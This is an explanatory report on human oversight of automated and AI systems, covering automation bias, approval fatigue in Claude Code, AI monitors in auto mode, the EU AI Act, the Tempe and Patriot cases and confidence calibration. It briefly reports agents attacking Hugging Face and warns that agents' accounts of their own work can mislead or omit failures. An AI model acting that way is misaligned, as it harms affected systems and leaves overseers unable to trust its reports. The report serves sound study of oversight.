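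*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested how a commercial AI affected ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined mammograms without the AI and then, six weeks later, with it. The 60 test cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. On those cancers, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's trade report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at those images slightly less closely when using the AI.

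False alarms did no such damage. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without it, so they weren't simply obeying the marks. Their performance seems to have suffered when a mark was absent, because they took that as a sign that there was nothing to find. The study had only ten readers, and the AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 test cases, so it can't establish how large this effect is in ordinary screening. But it suggests a weakness in the bank's arrangement, where the analyst sees only payments that the model wants to block. She never sees a fraudulent payment that the model passes, so improving the approval screen won't help her catch it.

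False alarms can still mislead less experienced people. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of brain scans unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI had raised a false alarm. The most experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. The study had only nine readers, so it is weak evidence that false alarms don't mislead experts, especially given the results of Dratsch and colleagues.

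### Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine?

Reviewers might defer to a colleague in the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a larger test of whether the label matters, with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

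Each teacher saw a student's exercise with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI. In the harsh version, the student had four of five answers right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one right and deserved a 2. A list showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark without knowing the subject. They then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

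Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when the marks were attributed to "the AI" than when they were attributed to "a colleague". Their own marks were on average 1.59 points from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.39 points with the colleague label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by about 0.3 points, or 22%. The label made no significant difference when the original mark was too lenient.

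The label's effect is real but modest compared with how far off teachers' marks were under either label. The suggested mark was three points off, and one multiplication would have given the correct mark, but the average teacher's final mark was still 1.4 to 1.9 points off. Teachers may have had other reasons for their marks, such as crediting effort, so not all of this gap is a failure to check. Much of it looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number you have already seen, whoever supplied it.

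It is less clear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers seeing the harsh AI as competent. But teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The researchers also asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, so some answers may have been attempts to justify those marks. Deference seemed strongest among younger teachers and those confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but they don't suggest that a bank could solve the problem by hiring analysts who are good with computers.

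### Checking the wrong thing

Reviewers can miss errors even when they work hard, though some automation bias is surely laziness. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 programmers oversee a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Each programmer handled six short tasks. In two of them, the researchers had made the agent produce a silent defect, meaning code that broke one of the stated requirements but passed the automated checks. The programmers knew that those checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent, and they handed it over when they were satisfied.

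The programmers resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round. After seeing how their first solutions had done, they resolved 18 of 35 in the second. Their confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed over a defective solution, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 reviews, the programmer did more than run the compulsory test. But in 23 of those, the extra checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the defective code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but running the supplied example again might not, and neither might a sensible test with a cancelled charge. Programmers produced evidence that exposed the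 defect in 35 reviews, but in five of those they looked at it and still didn't see the problem.

This suggests that telling reviewers to be careful has limited value unless they know what could go wrong. Programming skill helped, with beginners resolving 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Results varied even more by defect, from 75% of cases resolved in the billing task to 8% in the hardest task. A single correction rate for "human review" is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know which errors the reviewers faced.

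A visible failure seemed to make programmers more alert, though perhaps not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task whose checks had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues rightly call the result suggestive.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. A manager who planned capacity from the faster reviews would expect each person to finish about ten tasks an hour, but the rate for reviews where the defect was caught was between five and six. Some of the extra time went on repairing the code, so we can't conclude that programmers would have caught the defects they missed if they had spent five more minutes on each task.

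### Approving commands by the dozen

Coding agents also ask for approval before actions such as running a command or changing a file. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI company Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when its agent, Claude Code, asks so often that people stop paying attention.

Anthropic later reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts. The high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users review requests carelessly, because if only one command in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. People may also reject a plan because they want something different, not because they have found a mistake. Still, people probably read plans more carefully, since a plan comes up once and describes something they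 care about, while permission requests interrupt the work dozens of times.

An experiment in the same announcement gives better evidence, because it includes commands that people should have refused. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, through a research company, to do coding work. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Early in a session about 17% did so, and after 50 or more requests about 5%. (Testers who got through that many requests may have been hastier people to begin with, so fatigue might not explain the whole decline.)

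Anthropic gave the same 1,053 commands to its "auto mode", in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers had stopped six that auto mode let through, so keeping them as a second check would have raised the total to 943.

These numbers warrant some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the requests, and the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. The announcement also doesn't report how often testers or auto mode would have refused harmless commands in the experiment, so we can compare them only on dangerous ones. Even so, a correction rate of 13.6% for "clearly dangerous" commands is very low, and users would have to be much more motivated than the testers for this approval step to be a good safeguard.

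By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had already created rules that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all approval requests switched off. People may therefore bypass an approval step that interrupts them too often. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, which moves those users from human-in-the-loop to roughly human-on-the-loop oversight. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when a change affects important live systems.

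### What EU law asks of the overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. The duty falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop the systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

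The Act doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output beforehand, so a provider can satisfy Article 14 with a person on the loop. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Our bank would have to comply for a model that scores loan applicants, but not for its fraud model, because the Act's list of high-risk uses excludes financial fraud detection.

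None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The delay covers most of the high-risk obligations, not only oversight, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

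There is little evidence that awareness of automation bias is enough, so it is an odd thing to require. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who had been told that the AI could make mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 81.6% of those who hadn't been told. But the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong didn't differ significantly. Knowing that a system sometimes errs is also much easier than recognising an error in a particular case. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't stop wrong advice from affecting the doctors' reasoning.

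The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. At the bank, for example, the company that sold the model can write an excellent warning, but the bank decides how many analysts to employ, how much time they get and what happens to those who refuse to approve an output.

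### Who answers for the mistake

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Worse, in his view, the requirement legitimises flawed systems. An agency with a dubious algorithm can point to the official who reviews the algorithm's output, and whether the agency should use the algorithm at all gets less attention. Green wants agencies to justify the algorithm first and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, with public review of both before they adopt anything.

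In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as the crumple zone protects the driver in a crash. At the bank, the analyst with 90 seconds per payment would have her name on every wrong block, while the manager who decided on four analysts rather than 16 would not. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly conclude that programmers can keep formal responsibility for code without understanding it well enough to exercise that responsibility.

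Weak oversight can still catch errors that would otherwise go through. Even the programmers who were so confident in their mistakes resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. This supports mandatory review when wrong overrides are rare or do little harm, but not when reviewers introduce more errors than they correct, as the doctors did in four of the seven clinical studies. The AI Act also doesn't rely on the overseer alone, since it separately requires risk management, good data and adequate accuracy. This weakens Green's criticism of the Act in particular, though a company may still advertise its human reviewer without mentioning the other safeguards.

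Accountability is harder to settle, because removing the reviewer would spare her unfair blame but leave nobody to sign off on a block. Elish's argument seems to support matching blame to control more than removing her. If the bank sets the pace, it should answer for the errors that pace causes. Courts may soon have to decide such cases. Sánchez cites a report that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI is a possible factor.

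Green's demand for evidence is also easier to meet than it sounds. Anthropic measured its testers' correction rate by planting one dangerous command in each session. A bank could run a similar test with old payments whose outcomes it already knows, before a customer or regulator asks how reliable the analyst's approval is. If the test included both correct and wrong blocks, the bank would learn both rates it needs, how often the analyst overturns wrong blocks and how often correct ones.

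## Supervising a system while it runs

An overseer on the loop has to step in only when something goes wrong. For most of a shift, this is easier than approving every output, but the overseer has to notice when the system needs stopping and stop it in time to make a difference.

### A time budget for stepping in

Stepping in takes five steps. The overseer has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it. Then the command has to reach the system and take effect. The overseer prevents the harm only if

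notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < time from first sign to harm

Suppose a test car is driving itself at 44 mph with a person behind the wheel. It comes out of a bend when a pedestrian is crossing the road 3.9 seconds ahead. The car takes 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking. Both figures come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The other figures for the car are guesses that assume an alert driver whose foot is already over the brake.

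Suppose our bank has an AI agent that writes to customers. The agent queues a letter with the wrong interest rate for 12,000 people, and the mail system sends queued letters after two minutes. An employee checks the agent's log every five minutes.

| Step | Test car | Letter-writing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.6 seconds | Up to 5 minutes |
| Understand | 0.5 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Decide | 0.2 seconds | 20 seconds |
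| Act | 0.3 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Command takes effect | 2.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| **Total** | 3.7 seconds | Up to 6 minutes 20 seconds |
| **Time from first sign to harm** | 3.9 seconds | 2 minutes |

The driver succeeds with 0.2 seconds to spare. In reality she has about a second more, because a braking car takes longer to reach the pedestrian. At the braking force measured in Tempe, the car needs about 70 feet to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. A single long glance at a screen could still use up her whole margin.

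For the letter, the last four steps take 80 seconds, which leaves 40 seconds for noticing. An employee who checks every five minutes would look within those 40 seconds only about 13% of the time. Even if the employee understood the problem and decided instantly, they would be in time in only a third of cases. If the bank made the mail system wait ten minutes before sending, a check would always come early enough, and no customer would mind. Delaying the harm is often more practical than speeding up the person, though it's harder with a car, which can only drive more slowly.

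Supervising from a distance leaves less time to intervene. In an essay for the Carnegie Council, Leins and Kaspersen list network delay among the extra risks of remote supervision. A remote driver sees the road slightly late, and the command to brake takes time to travel back. If the two delays add up to half a second, a car at 44 mph travels another 32 feet.

### Why people stop noticing

During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He sat volunteers in front of a blank dial with a pointer that moved one step every second. They had to press a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. In two-hour sessions, people missed noticeably more of the double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the *vigilance decrement*.

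Mackworth's volunteers, who had no automation to rely on, got worse because hardly anything happened. An overseer of an automated system has another reason to stop looking, because the system is usually right. The NTSB calls the result automation complacency, and cites research in which people were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed. Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias, but a complacent overseer may not be looking at the output at all.

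The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the larger problem in her essay "Ironies of automation" (1983), which drew on industrial control rooms. A designer automates a job because people are unreliable at it, she argued, but then leaves people the parts that the designer couldn't automate. They have to watch the machine, which Mackworth's work suggests they can't do well for long, and take over when it fails. Taking over requires practice and a current picture of what the process is doing, and an operator gets both mainly by running the process by hand. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents: the more an agent does alone, the less prepared its user is to step in. (A later section covers the loss of skill.)

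Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of Bainbridge's argument in a 1995 experiment. Volunteers made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. Some decided everything themselves, some decided with the system's advice, and some watched while it made the decisions. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it. Those who had been watching took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand throughout. They also had poorer *situation awareness*, meaning a grasp of what was going on and what it implied.

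Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information. If they are right, making overseers look at the screen isn't enough, because a person can see everything on it and still need extra time for the "understand" step if they haven't been thinking the problem through. Their experiment was a laboratory task with an expert system from the 1990s, so we can't use it to estimate how many extra seconds a safety driver or a programmer would need. Still, it gives designers a reason to keep the overseer involved in some of the decisions.

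### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The operator behind the wheel was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What the operator did |
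|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian by radar and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | Looked up at about this time |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road but had not yet steered or braked |
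| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the steering wheel |

The car detected the pedestrian early enough but didn't correctly predict where she was going. Its software didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it had to predict her path from scratch.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin a response that prevented the crash. This operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. The investigators named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause,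 but they also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

About 19 minutes earlier, the car had alerted the operator that it was handing back control, and she took control three seconds later. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car first detected the emergency, would therefore probably have come too late for her. Uber's engineers had suppressed both braking and the alert for the first second after detection because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Their design therefore depended on the operator noticing the danger unaided.

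Uber had also set the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The emergency braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The true number prevented may be lower, because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a separate closed-course test in Britain also found that the car stopped in time or slowed considerably.

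About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The second operator had taken notes while the first watched the road. After the change, one person had to watch the road and enter notes on a tablet, with no colleague to notice if she stopped watching. Supervisors could have seen her behaviour on recordings from the inward-facing camera, but they told investigators they rarely reviewed them. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs.

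When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and installed cameras that sound an alert if the driver looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. The limits and alerts address the vigilance problem directly, although the cameras can detect only where the driver is looking. Emergency braking seems the better protection against a crash like this one, because it doesn't depend on the driver noticing anything.

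### The Patriot shootings

Unlike the overseer in Tempe, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system were watching during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but they had poor information and little time to question the system's output.

On 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. On 2 April, Patriots also shot down an American F/A-18C, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

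Ivor Caplin, a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the British board of inquiry had found that the crew followed its rules for self-defence (Caplin, 2004). His statement also listed the failure of the Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment as a contributing factor. This equipment answers a radio query with a code that marks an aircraft as friendly. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working normally. So neither the people in the aircraft nor those on the ground had a warning that the main check had failed.

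The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's performance in the whole war. It found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when operators hardly have time for anything else. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false alarms, and an operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong about half the time.

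The crews also lacked independent evidence. The panel wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" because links with other radar systems were poor. Training, rather than boredom, had also reduced the crews' situation awareness. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of all the aircraft around them.

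The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support them. It also recommended that the Pentagon fix the friend-or-foe equipment, which had already performed badly in exercises. The second recommendation matters at least as much, since a crew with more control but the same faulty information might well have fired anyway. CNAS published *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's work on operator vigilance after the shootings. CNAS's introduction to the report attributes the shootings to a complex mix of human and machine failures. The Defense Science Board also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage. Slower, more sceptical crews might have spared the two aircraft but let a missile through.

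### What the Pentagon requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets the US rules for autonomous weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, so a weapon can meet the requirement with a human on the loop, or even out of it.

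Several of the directive's other requirements concern how operators intervene. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching it on and off. The weapon must finish its task within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further instructions from the operator. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. These requirements are sensible, but the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to react, so a crew with a readable display could still have too few seconds to act on it.

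Senior officials must normally review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. The directive exempts some human-supervised weapons from these reviews, including those that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Supervisors of these weapons have the least time to correct a mistake. The weapons must still meet the testing and design rules, but given what happened in 2003, it's hard to see why they should be exempt from the extra review.

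### One person, several systems

Much of the economic appeal of on-the-loop oversight is that one person can supervise many systems. Researchers who study how people control robots, among them Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, call the number that one person can handle the *fan-out*. A simple estimate needs the time that each system can run alone and the time that each intervention takes:

fan-out = (time alone + time per intervention) ÷ time per intervention

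Suppose a delivery robot runs for nine minutes on average before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. Each robot then takes up one minute of the overseer's time in every ten, so one person can in principle look after ten robots, a fan-out of ten. The time per intervention has to include the time needed to understand the robot's situation. If that adds a minute, the fan-out falls to 5.5.

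The formula's figure of ten is right only if the robots call for help one at a time. If both times vary randomly around their averages (following an exponential distribution), some robots will call while the overseer is busy with another. The average wait for the overseer is then about two minutes with ten robots and about half a minute with five. This wait counts against the time budget. If a stuck robot begins to cause harm after 90 seconds, an overseer with ten robots will often be too late.

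Waits are longer when the calls have a common cause. If a network fault stops all ten robots at the same moment, the overseer reaches the last one after nine minutes. A company that plans its staff from average demand will therefore be short of people when many robots need help at once.

The formula also assumes that a system can detect when it needs help. Uber's car didn't alert its operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. To catch a failure like that, the overseer has to watch the car continuously, which keeps the fan-out close to one however rarely the car fails.

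Driverless-taxi companies deal with this by leaving urgent decisions to the car. At Waymo, which operates in several American cities, cars can request advice from remote staff, for example on how to get round a blocked street, but the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. A network delay matters much less for advice to a stationary car than for emergency braking. In February 2026 Waymo's safety chief told a US Senate committee that these workers give guidance but don't drive the cars, and that some of them are in the Philippines. Tesla was more cautious when it launched its service in Austin in June 2025, putting an employee in the passenger seat of each car.

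Remote advisers can still receive too many requests at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask staff to confirm. Waymo said that so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Stopping to ask is a cautious default, but a car that waits too long in a junction also causes harm.

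### Watching AI agents work

Someone overseeing AI agents usually has more than a second to react, but also has far more to read. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which one scientist supervised a team of agents, with every message recorded. The agents ran an X-ray instrument at a US national laboratory to map how tiny crystals were arranged in a film. A lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks for four other agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement and drew live charts.

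Other AI models then reviewed the transcripts and identified who made each error and who first caught it. The results for the subordinate agents' errors are below.

| | Errors | Scientist caught | Lead agent caught | The same agent caught | Another subordinate caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 24 | 3 (12%) | 12 (50%) | 8 (33%) | 1 (4%) |
| Experiment 2 | 64 | 8 (12%) | 31 (48%) | 14 (22%) | 11 (17%) |
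| Experiment 3 | 57 | 15 (26%) | 23 (40%) | 17 (30%) | 2 (4%) |

These percentages cover only the errors that somebody caught, because the transcripts don't reveal any others, so they aren't correction rates. Nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed, and the scientist may have caught a smaller share of all errors than the percentages suggest, but not a larger one. The percentages also don't show that the scientist was careless, because an agent may have caught many of the errors before a person could have seen them. The study involved only one scientist and one instrument. Human and AI checkers confirmed most, but not all, of the chains of messages they reviewed.

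The kinds of error the scientist caught are more informative than the percentages. In the third experiment, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as close as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. But the scientist saw on a chart that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and one of the subordinate agents then found the fault in its code. The chart gave the scientist evidence that didn't depend on the agents' messages. Agents tended to find problems in code and logs, whereas the scientist noticed results that made no physical sense.

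Over more than 50 hours of work, the agents sent nearly 4,000 messages and produced about 6.6 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models write. Reading all of this at an ordinary speed would take roughly 300 hours, so one person could not have kept up. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents in general produce too much for people to read, and add that an agent's account of its own work can be misleading or leave out failures. An overseer who relies on the agent's summary to save time may therefore miss what went wrong.

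Noticing a problem can also take much longer than a shift. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, and the company traced the activity to them on 20 July.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations using agents rotate overseers to protect their attention and train them to recognise fatigue. They suggest that developers add deliberate pauses at important points and displays that help a returning user work out what has happened. Pauses should help most before irreversible actions, because the system then waits and the time budget no longer matters. In effect, they put the overseer back in the loop for those few actions. Too many pauses, though, are likely to bring back the approval fatigue seen with coding agents.

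The scientist on the X-ray team could also close the program that connected the agents to the instrument. This would cut the agents off immediately, but somebody had to notice a problem first. Luthra and colleagues explain that the instrument's main protection against unsafe movement was a set of limits on its motors, which applied whether or not the scientist was watching.

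## How an AI system's confidence is computed and tested

An overseer who can't check everything needs to know which outputs are most likely to be wrong. To help with this, many AI systems attach a confidence figure to their outputs, like the 92% beside "block" on our analyst's screen. Whether she should believe it depends on how the system computed it and how accurate such figures have been in the past.

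### Where the number comes from

A classifier such as the fraud model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each payment. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a logit z into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and one of 2.44 becomes 92%. When there are more than two possible answers, a classifier computes a logit for each, and a similar formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%. The model's confidence is the highest of these probabilities.

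This number requires no extra computation, but the formula produces well-formed probabilities from any logits, good or bad. Training can also inflate these probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explained in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

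Language models also compute such a probability for each token they might write next. These probabilities depend on wording as well as truth, so they are awkward to use for a long answer. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) credits a 2022 method called P(True) to Kadavath and colleagues. In this method, the model judges whether its own answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability it gives to "true".

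A developer can also compute confidence from agreement, by asking a language model the same question ten times, with some randomness in each run, and counting how many answers match the most common one. Eight matches give a confidence of 80%. If the answers are free text, a second model has to group those that mean the same thing. A bank could likewise train several fraud models and check whether they agree. But agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

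The method that takes the least computation is to ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), who review such methods in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, warn that this percentage may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual uncertainty.

Researchers can also train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict whether a model's answer is right from its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They train the probe on activations recorded for answers they have already marked right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe can extract a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy, and that the activation pattern carrying this estimate is almost unrelated to the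 one behind the model's stated confidence. A model's activations can therefore contain information about its errors that its stated confidence does not reflect.

| Source | Extra cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Almost none | The model's probabilities |
| Agreement among repeated samples | One full run per sample | Answers only |
| Agreement among several models | Building or buying each model, and running all of them | Answers only |
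| Stated confidence | A few more words of output | Answers only |
| Probe on activations | Marked answers for training, then very little | The model's inside |

Wang and Zhang note that companies selling access to language models often withhold the probabilities and activations. A bank that rents such a model may therefore be limited to stated confidence and agreement.

### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. To test this, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy.

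Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) did so for a very hard task in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. The researchers excluded 13, mostly because somebody had already solved them or because the wording was faulty. These are the other 87:

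| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) | 47.7 points |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) | 56.8 points |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) | 54.8 points |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) | 45.0 points |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 (0%) | 90.0 points |

The usual summary of such a table is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. It averages the gaps, giving each band a weight equal to its share of the answers:

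ECE = Σ (answers in band ÷ all answers) × |average confidence in band − accuracy in band|

The calibration error here is 0.513, or about 51 percentage points; perfect calibration would give zero. The model should have solved about 54 of the problems by its own estimates, but it solved nine.

That is very poor calibration, although the design made overconfidence more likely. The model kept only problems it rated at 50% or higher, and selecting high estimates tends to favor overestimates. It was also predicting whether it would find a proof, which is a different task from judging an answer it has already produced.

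The ECE changes with the choice of bands, and it doesn't show whether the model was too confident or not confident enough. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. Suppose the fraud model gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of domestic and foreign payments, but is right on 95% of the domestic ones and 65% of the foreign ones. It is right on 80% overall, so the ECE is zero, even though its confidence is too low for every domestic payment and too high for every foreign one.

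The Brier score is an alternative that doesn't use bands. Each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between these values and the system's confidence. Lower scores are better. The score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't measure calibration alone.

### Discrimination

Good calibration isn't enough to help an overseer decide which outputs to check. If a model gives every payment a confidence of 90% and is right on 90% of them, it is perfectly calibrated. But an analyst with time to check 20 of every 100 payments can't use those scores to choose which 20. If she picks at random, she will see about two of the ten errors.

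Suppose another model, also right on 90 of 100 payments, assigns 97.5% confidence to 80 of them and 60% to the other 20. It is wrong on two of the first group and eight of the second. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but the analyst can check the 20 low-confidence payments and see eight of the ten errors.

The second model has better discrimination. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Wang, Khosla and colleagues used to score their cancer detector. For confidence scores, the curve shows the shares of right and wrong answers that lie above each possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one, with ties again counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, the same as random numbers, and the second scores 0.83.

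To get a feel for the scale, suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases and the analyst checks the least confident fifth. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, we can calculate how many of the errors she will see:

| AUC | Share of the errors among the cases she checks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 42% |
| 0.8 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 76% |

(The second model above does better than its AUC of 0.83 suggests, because its doubtful group is exactly as large as the number of payments she can check.)

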